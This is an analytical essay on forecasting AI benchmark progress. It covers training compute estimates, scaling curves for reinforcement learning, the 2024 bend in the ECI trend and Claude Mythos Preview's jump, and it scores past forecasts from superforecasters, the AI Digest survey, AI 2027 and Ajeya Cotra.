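Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Developers had been able to improve models by scaling up post-training with little increase in total compute, because post-training used such a small share of it. According to one estimate, they were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, and further growth would then require much more total compute.

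OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but there appears to be no public estimate of its training compute, so the prediction remains unresolved. Costa found the same lack of disclosure for other closed models released in 2026.

Some indirect evidence suggests that such a training run was possible. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that GPT-4 took about 25,000 A100 chips and 90 to 100 days, and You considers an H100 about three times as good as an A100. On Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5 would then have used roughly 5 to 20 times as much compute as GPT-4. Lee (2025) calculated for Epoch AI, in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 such runs a month. Over three months, that is more than 60 times GPT-4's compute. The industry therefore had enough capacity to exceed GPT-4.5's training compute,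 but we can't infer from this whether OpenAI used that capacity for GPT-6.

Transformer also reports that You expected no new pretraining run to reach 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. This is compatible with Epoch AI's prediction, because GPT-6 could have used more compute than GPT-4.5 and still stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

If post-training matters this much, a forecaster would like a scaling law for it. Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning does follow a predictable curve when the recipe is stable:

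R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that give a correct answer after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R would approach with unlimited compute. B sets how steep the curve is, and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, so together they describe how quickly the model approaches that ceiling.

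This distinction matters because the recipe that looks best early on may have the lower ceiling. Suppose two recipes start from 25%. Recipe X has a ceiling of 55%, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.5. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 65%, a midpoint of 6,000 and B = 1. (All these numbers are invented.)

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 31% |
| 4,000 | 47% | 41% |
| 16,000 | 54% | 54% |
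| 64,000 | 55% | 62% |

A developer who compared them at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose X and end up with the worse model.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. They left about the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made it less stable. In the largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000 very closely. Their extrapolation from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours for a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, was also close. Three repeated runs gave an error margin of about 2 points for the curve's ceiling.

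They also tested which parts of the recipe change the ceiling and which mainly change the speed:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Calculating the final layer at 32-bit precision | ceiling rose from 52% to 61% with the basic recipe |
| Replacing the DAPO training objective with CISPO or GSPO | much higher ceiling with the basic recipe |
| Allowing longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | slower at first, but a higher ceiling |
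| Using larger batches | slower at first, but a higher ceiling |
| Using a larger model | much higher ceiling |
| Reducing the time that chips spend idle | mainly faster |
| Changing how the objective averages and normalises rewards | mainly faster |
| Changing which problems the model practises on | mainly faster |

The 9-point difference in the first row came from a small technical detail, the numerical precision used in reinforcement learning. One program generates the model's answers and another updates the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to these differences, and higher precision reduces them. Very few outsiders would know which precision a developer used.

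However, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. Most of the resulting models had similar ceilings. Going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still reduced Llama 4 Scout's performance. Going back to the DAPO objective mainly slowed training. As with the architectural changes in the previous section, a forecaster therefore can't add up the benefits of separate improvements.

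These curves also extrapolate over a much shorter range than those for pretraining. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. Khatri and colleagues used the earlier part of a run to predict its results at two to three times as much compute. Such a prediction can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but outsiders can't make it because they never see the earlier results.

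### From training problems to other benchmarks

Khatri and colleagues held out some problems from the same collection they used for training. Accuracy on these problems generally rose along with scores on other benchmarks, but when training used small batches, the other scores stopped improving while accuracy on the held-out problems was still rising.

Cheng and colleagues tested the curves on different kinds of tasks. They fitted the two Qwen models' scores over the first 200 training steps and predicted them up to step 350, at almost twice the compute. They compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula:

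R = R₀ + k × log(C/C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of compute and k is the gain for each unit of log compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were nearly indistinguishable, with an average R² above 0.99, so the early fit didn't show which forecast to trust. The formulas diverged later because only the sigmoid levels off. The scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithm. The scores of the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, so the logarithmic formula increasingly overestimated them.

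Predictions for mathematics and for the average across benchmarks were reliable up to about twice the compute, but predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified model of reinforcement learning, in which training changes how often the AI chooses each way of solving a problem. Each formula is only an approximation over a limited range of compute in this derivation, which is another reason not to extrapolate very far.

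### One model, several scores

Even a finished model doesn't have a single score on a benchmark, because the result depends on how much inference compute it may use. The simplest way to use more is to make repeated attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The benchmark score, called Pass@N, is the average of this over all the problems.

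Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance on every problem. With one attempt per problem, they score 50% and 10%. With ten attempts, if one success is enough, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 65%. So which model is better depends on the number of attempts, and forecasters can't convert a one-attempt score into a ten-attempt score without knowing how the chance of success varies between problems.

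Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base scored 3.8% on BoxNet, a planning task, with one attempt and 34.0% with 1,024. Its successes must have come almost entirely from about a third of the problems, where its average chance per attempt was roughly 11%. If it had a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them in 1,024 attempts.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised both BoxNet scores, to 9.9% and 51.0%. On mathematics benchmarks, though, it usually raised the score with one attempt and lowered the score with 1,024. One likely reason for the drop is that the model's attempts became more alike, and extra attempts help less when they repeat the same mistake. Across 240 questions from six benchmarks, the average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

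Pass@N can also overstate what a user will get. It counts a problem as solved if any of the N attempts is correct, but someone still has to identify the correct one. That is easy when a program can test the answer, and much harder for an open-ended question.

Reasoning models can also use more inference compute on a single attempt by writing a longer chain of reasoning. Developers often offer several reasoning settings, which is why Zhu counted configurations instead of models. A forecast has to specify the reasoning setting, the number of attempts, any limit on tokens or cost, and the agent software, because the same model can score differently when these change.

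## Telling an exceptional model from a change of trend

Capabilities began to improve faster at roughly the time developers turned to reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the ECI rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been about 7 points too low after a year. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, a 7-point gap corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in METR's time horizon.

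### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the records, it still scored better on AIC 90% of the time and on BIC about 80% of the time.

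The size and date of the bend are less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Even the end of that range comes before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models, and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out. We should therefore expect an early breakpoint if scores jumped in September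 2024 and then grew faster.

A stricter test supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and used them to predict later data, repeating the process as each new model was added. It did this for four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test couldn't establish an exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, though only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models.

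One model-specific detail, whether a model reasons, made an aggregate trend more accurate. But a forecaster in mid-2024 couldn't have used it, because no reasoning models existed yet to fit a line to. It also helps little with new releases, since Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

The acceleration may also be narrower than it appears from the ECI. Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

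### Whether the scale bent instead

The bend may also come from the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so one point can represent different amounts of improvement at different places on the scale. The ECI's formula assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Under this assumption, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. Without it, benchmark scores can still rank models, but they can't determine the distances between them. An analyst could then stretch the upper part of the scale and turn a straight line into a bent one, while fitting the scores just as well.

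Epoch AI treats the ECI as a linear scale, on which a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere and a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. The choice of scale affects how large an improvement looks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12. Measured in minutes, that increase was larger than all earlier progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings. Opus 4.6's ECI score was 5 points higher.

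The essay also suggests how the 2024 bend could have arisen without faster progress. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Their fitted slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so they separate models of similar ability more sharply. METR's task suite similarly switches from very short software actions to longer tasks, and its trend bends close to that switch. If both scales changed in the same way, their agreement isn't independent evidence of an acceleration. WeirdML is a single benchmark with no such switch, and it shows no bend.

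This evidence is suggestive but, as the essay acknowledges, far from conclusive. The WeirdML result fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, because developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. A fixed benchmark informative about both 2022 and 2026 models would be a better test, but very few cover such a wide range.

Someone predicting the next ECI score doesn't need to know whether the models or the benchmarks caused the bend, as long as new benchmarks are of the same kind. If benchmark designers switched to very different tasks, the ECI trend could bend again even if models kept improving at the same rate. The cause matters more to someone using the ECI to predict real-world usefulness, which may not show the same bend.

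### What one point above the line implies

The 2024 bend in the trend became clear only after many models had come out. When a single new model scores far above the trend line, the excess could be noise, the result of one advance, or the start of a steeper trend. Each explanation implies a different forecast for the next model.

Suppose a developer releases six models four months apart, and their scores rise steadily from 100 to 120, or one point a month. A seventh model comes out two months later and scores 128, when the trend predicts 122. What should we predict for a model released four months after that?

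If the extra 6 points are noise, perhaps because the benchmarks happened to suit the model, the next model should return to the old line and score 126, which is less than its predecessor. If they come from an advance that later models keep, while growth continues at the old rate, the forecast is 132. If the trend has become steeper, the forecast depends on where the analyst puts the breakpoint. The table measures the new slope from the model at the breakpoint to the seventh model:

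| Breakpoint | Time before the seventh model | New slope (points a month) | Ratio to the old slope | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth model | 2 months | 4.0 | 4.0 | 144 |
| Fifth model | 6 months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 136 |
| Fourth model | 10 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 134 |

The same seven scores therefore support forecasts from 126 to 144. The latest breakpoint gives the largest ratio because it spreads the extra 6 points over the shortest period. That ratio also depends on the release date. If the developer had released the same seventh model two months later, the slope from the sixth model would have been 2 points a month instead of 4.

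Analysts also tend to look for a break after a surprising result. Epoch AI's September 2026 trend includes 13 record-setting reasoning models. If each had an independent 5% chance of landing above a 90% prediction interval, there would be a 49% chance of at least one doing so, even if the trend never changed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners because of the model's cybersecurity skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model uses an internal version of the ECI called the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

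Anthropic fitted two-piece trends to its own models that had set a company record, placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview. The range is wide mainly for the same reason as in the invented example.

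To estimate the error in each score, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy to give a precise score for a model at its level. Even these error bars may have been too narrow, because for a simple average, results from random 80% subsamples vary only about half as much as results from entirely new sets of benchmarks would.

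Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, refitting the index at each past release date using only the data available then. Hard benchmarks are usually scarce when a frontier model comes out, so every such model might look like a break in the trend at first, in which case Mythos Preview's position would mean little. It also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the bend remained. Anthropic concluded that the trend had bent upwards, but that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and methods.

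Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks for its index, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Todd wrote in a newsletter that Epoch AI had no official ECI score for the model, but that outside parties estimated that it was on trend. These estimates are informal, but they are a reason not to assume that the model's lead on Anthropic's index would appear on another.

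### Why the cause matters for the next model

Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time hadn't helped much. It gave outside reviewers more details but didn't publish them, because they would have revealed sensitive research.

If AI had done much of the research, each better model could help build the next one faster, which would make a steeper trend more likely. A human discovery is more consistent with a one-time gain, although it could also lead to a series of improvements, as reasoning training did.

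Anthropic gave other reasons to doubt that AI had greatly accelerated its progress. In a survey, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Staff had also made several early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind.

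Outsiders can't check most of this, and they couldn't have used the research advances to predict Mythos Preview's scores because they didn't know the advances existed. Even a description would have helped them only a little, because a new method's effect depends on the rest of the recipe and the scale of training. Anthropic could measure that effect directly. It had seen early signs of unusually strong capabilities during training, and its staff had been using a version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Someone with only public information would have done best to extend the trend and allow for a large error in either direction.

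### How broad the gain was

A forecaster also needs to know which skills improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index called the Cyber-ECI. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, in which a model works out how to attack a known software weakness. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a large improvement there, but the evidence on vulnerability discovery, which means finding new weaknesses, was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. Mythos Preview found one minor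 vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited software library that AI tools had already scanned.

Some early comparisons understated Mythos Preview's lead. One reason is that they used an earlier checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners. Another is that both models scored close to the maximum on several of the older benchmarks.

The gain wasn't limited to cybersecurity, however. On one task, Mythos Preview sped up the training of a language model 52-fold, compared with 34-fold for Opus 4.6. In an outside test based on unpublished machine-learning research, it rediscovered four of five key insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. The size of the lead on any general index therefore depends partly on how many of its benchmarks test the skills that improved most.

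### What later models did to the trend

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the system card for Opus 4.7, it extended the AECI trend for models up to Opus 4.6, a rise of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it. Unequal intervals on the AECI scale might exaggerate the 5.8-point gap, but they can't explain why the later model scored lower.

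Epoch AI's September 2026 scores allow a rough test of the three interpretations. A straight line through the eight Anthropic models that set company records on the public ECI, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, rises by 14.3 points a year. The table compares the actual scores with three forecasts based on this line. The first extends the line, and the second adds a lasting gain of 5.8 points. The third adds the same gain on 7 April and then assumes scores rise 1.86 times as fast as before, the lowest of Anthropic's ratios.

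| Model | Release date (2026) | Actual ECI | Old trend | Lasting gain | Steeper trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 156.0 | 161.8 | 162.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 157.6 | 163.4 | 165.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 158.1 | 163.9 | 166.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 159.9 | 165.7 | 169.3 |
| Average error | | | 1.6 | 4.3 | 6.2 |

The old trend was the most accurate overall, and the steeper trend was the least accurate. For Fable 5, however, the old trend was 4.4 points too low, and the lasting gain gave the best forecast. The test assumes that Mythos Preview would have had the same lead on the public index. With a smaller lead there, both alternatives would have done somewhat better. A forecaster in April would also have had slightly different numbers, because Epoch AI has since refitted the index.

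The gain seems to have appeared in some of Anthropic's models before others. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete cyberattacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time in April, while Opus 4.8 succeeded only 16.6% of the time in late May. Claude Mythos 5, released on the same day as Fable 5, reached 36.7%. For a few months, therefore, whether a new Anthropic model was a Mythos or an Opus was a better predictor of its cybersecurity skills than its release date.

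These data show no sign that the whole industry's frontier became steeper. A line through the record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026 rises by 13.4 points a year. It predicts 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 161.1 for Fable 5 in June. They scored 2.3 and 1.4 points higher. But by 1 September the line had reached 164.2, and Fable 5's 162.5 was still the highest score in Epoch AI's data.

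Time horizons lead to a similar conclusion. Some observers suggested that Mythos Preview might mark the start of much faster progress, and applied a threefold speed-up, about the middle of Anthropic's range, to METR's trend. That would cut the doubling time from 89 days, the figure since 2024, to about 30. From Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in April, the faster trend predicts about 2,400 hours by 20 November, more than a year of full-time work. The unchanged trend predicts about 70 hours, which is much closer to GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, even allowing for METR's change of tasks.

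Epoch AI's September data don't include GPT-6 or Claude Mythos 5.2, but its projection can be used to judge them. For a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026, the trend predicts an ECI of 168.8, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 175.0. If the industry's growth rate had risen 1.86-fold in April, the frontier would have reached about 175 by then, at the top of the interval. Even a near-doubling of the growth rate would take about eight months to show up in one model's score, but several records in a row above the trend could show it sooner.

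## How forecasts of new models turned out

People have published forecasts of AI benchmark scores since at least 2021. Some explained their reasoning, so we can compare forecasters who extended a trend with those who departed from it.

### Early forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They forecast the best scores on two benchmarks for June 2022, and the newsletter Planned Obsolescence later reviewed the results. On MMLU, they expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57%, but it rose to 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, they expected it to rise from about 7% to 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it rose to 50%.

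Extrapolating the trend in accuracy with model size would not have improved the forecasts for MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced the benchmark, reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower than the superforecasters'.

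A year later, Steinhardt made new forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Neither result was surprising, but two results are too few to show that a forecaster is well calibrated.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, collected forecasts from superforecasters and AI experts. Steinhardt judged that machine-learning researchers did reasonably well on MATH and MMLU, while the superforecasters' predictions were again too low. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's 2025 paper showing that both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY.

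Participants in the tournament also misjudged training costs, so even a perfect formula for predicting scores from compute would have given them the wrong answer. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4.5 came out five years before that date, and Epoch AI's ranges for its chips and training time imply a cost of $170 million to $790 million, assuming $2 an hour for each chip.

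### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The largest set of forecasts with known results comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site that publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

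Respondents predicted the best score on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
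| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average error was 10 points. A forecaster who assumed no change in scores would have been off by 40 points, or by 30 if they started from the higher SWE-bench and FrontierMath scores that OpenAI announced for o3 in December. So the respondents did know something about how fast scores were rising.

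The size of a forecast error also depends on the scale used to measure it. On the logit scale, the errors for SWE-bench and OSWorld are almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.57, and the error for Cybench is 1.03.

Two of the results are uncertain. The RE-Bench figure comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so the test wasn't yet in its final form when forecasters predicted the score.

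The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this overstates how well respondents predicted the result. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among responses submitted before the announcement and about 10 points too high among the larger group submitted afterwards. These errors offset each other in the combined median. If the survey had closed in mid-December, FrontierMath would have been its least accurate forecast.

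Epoch AI's analyst made a similar mistake in May 2025, expecting FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and considering 75% a reasonable forecast. This estimate drew on specific knowledge of the benchmark. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate problems might score close to 75%. But those levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems models could solve. The analyst also admitted giving too much weight to o3.

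Respondents could add 80% intervals to their forecasts, and roughly 130 to 150 people did so for each benchmark. If respondents were well calibrated, about 80% of these intervals would contain the result. The actual shares were 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-bench, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, an average of 81%. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of intervals contained the result. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

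### Why Cybench and SWE-bench went wrong

Epoch AI read the explanations respondents gave for their forecasts. For Cybench, some had not extrapolated from earlier scores and simply thought the benchmark looked hard. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on cybersecurity challenges might attract unwelcome scrutiny. For SWE-bench, some argued that laboratories were working especially hard on it, that its tasks suited reasoning models, and that scores tend to rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve.

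These explanations are plausible, but only a few dozen people gave any, so we can't tell from them why the median of about 350 Cybench forecasts was 20 points too low.

A statistical forecast from the same period casts doubt on them. Early in 2025, Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated frontier trends to January 2026 and predicted 66% on Cybench and 87% on SWE-bench for the better-elicited agents. Their errors were about −16 and +6 points, close to the survey's −20 and +7. Their method used no information about laboratories' priorities or willingness to publish. If everyone in the survey had adopted its prediction for Cybench, the median forecast would have improved by only 4 points.

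Inaccurate starting scores may have mattered more. The survey materials gave the best score on Cybench as 35%. The organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Going from 35% to the median forecast of 62% is a gain of 1.11 on the logit scale. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 71% and removed almost half of the error.

For SWE-bench, some forecasters started from o3's reported 72%. Binksmith and colleagues say that this score allowed five attempts at each problem, but the survey counted only single-attempt scores. The best eligible score in December was 62%. The gap between 62% and 72% is 0.44 on the logit scale, which is most of the 0.55 by which the median forecast was too high. But other forecasters started from 55%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

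The revenue question had the same problem. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of the year was $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, still well short of the result, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

The SWE-bench arguments may also count the laboratories' effort twice. Laboratories were already working hard on the benchmark in 2024, which helped produce the trend, so their focus would justify a forecast above the trend only if it was about to increase. The Cybench argument is about whether a result will be published rather than how capable the models are. A forecaster who takes it seriously should first predict how well the best model would do, then estimate the chance that someone will publish the result. The result could come from someone other than the model's developer, as the government's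 test of o1 showed.

### How reality compared with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI might develop until it takes over AI research. The scenario includes numerical predictions that can be checked. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on these measures during 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

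The scenario's SWE-bench forecast was one of the clearest misses. The forecast was that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Some of the survey's respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the measures. The group averaged over categories such as compute and revenue, which gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about compute. The time-horizon comparison is also ambiguous because the original graph contained an error. METR's 80% horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes four times out of five. It grew 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical curve from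 the model behind the graph at the scenario's pace.

By August 2026 the estimate had risen, with Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) putting the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The increase is partly due to a change in what they counted, because they had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the incorrect one for SWE-bench.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI will automate its own development became later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a laboratory's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months.

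The largest revision came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to derive an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (on a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4% in even their most aggressive model-based forecast. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

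The model may have been badly wrong, but METR's figure is only an estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration across that range, the AI-driven speed-up would be between 1.2 and 2.4 times, and the lower end would hardly be a surprise. Epoch AI's benchmark scores up to September showed no comparable speed-up across the industry, though faster research inside one laboratory would take time to appear in released models.

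This revision is also one of the few cases where evidence about a single developer changed a general forecast. The group had previously relied on trends in coding productivity, revenue and time horizons. It won't be clear until at least 2027 whether the new information made its forecasts more accurate.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. She submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and later reviewed them in Planned Obsolescence. Her benchmark forecasts were all too high except the one for FrontierMath, where o3 soon exceeded expectations. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was much too low.

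In January 2026, Cotra registered new forecasts for the end of the year, including a top ECI score of 169. This follows the trend almost exactly, since the top score was then 154 and adding the recent growth of 15.5 points a year gives 169.5. On Epoch AI's trend line, a record-setting model in early December would score almost the same, so the forecast still looks reasonable.

In two other cases, Cotra adjusted what a trend or formula implied. In one, an ECI of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath's original problems, but Cotra lowered this to about 80% because progress often slows as scores approach the maximum. The best score had reached 94% by September, so the adjustment made the forecast worse.

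The long-run trend in METR's 50% time horizon implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress had been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. This brought the forecast closer to METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which was roughly 40 hours, though on a new set of tasks.

Cotra had revised the forecast long before then. After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra looked at the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Large projects are easier to divide into parts than short tasks, so Cotra thought progress on long tasks might accelerate, and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours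 by the end of 2026.

So far, the revised forecast has been less accurate than the original. The original was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and the revision is too high by a factor of at least 2.5. A stronger model could still close that gap in the remaining weeks of the year. But the case resembles the FrontierMath forecasts after o3, when people reacted to a surprising result by moving their forecasts in the right direction but too far.

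Cotra also chose five kinds of task, and for each one described an easier version with an 80% chance of being possible by the end of 2026 and a harder version with a 20% chance. Cotra's interim scores from 13 August appear in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

| Kind of task | Easier version (80%) | Harder version (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
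| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film good enough for a festival: not done |
| Designing games | Make a poor but sellable visual novel: probably possible | Make a very good text game or visual novel: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |

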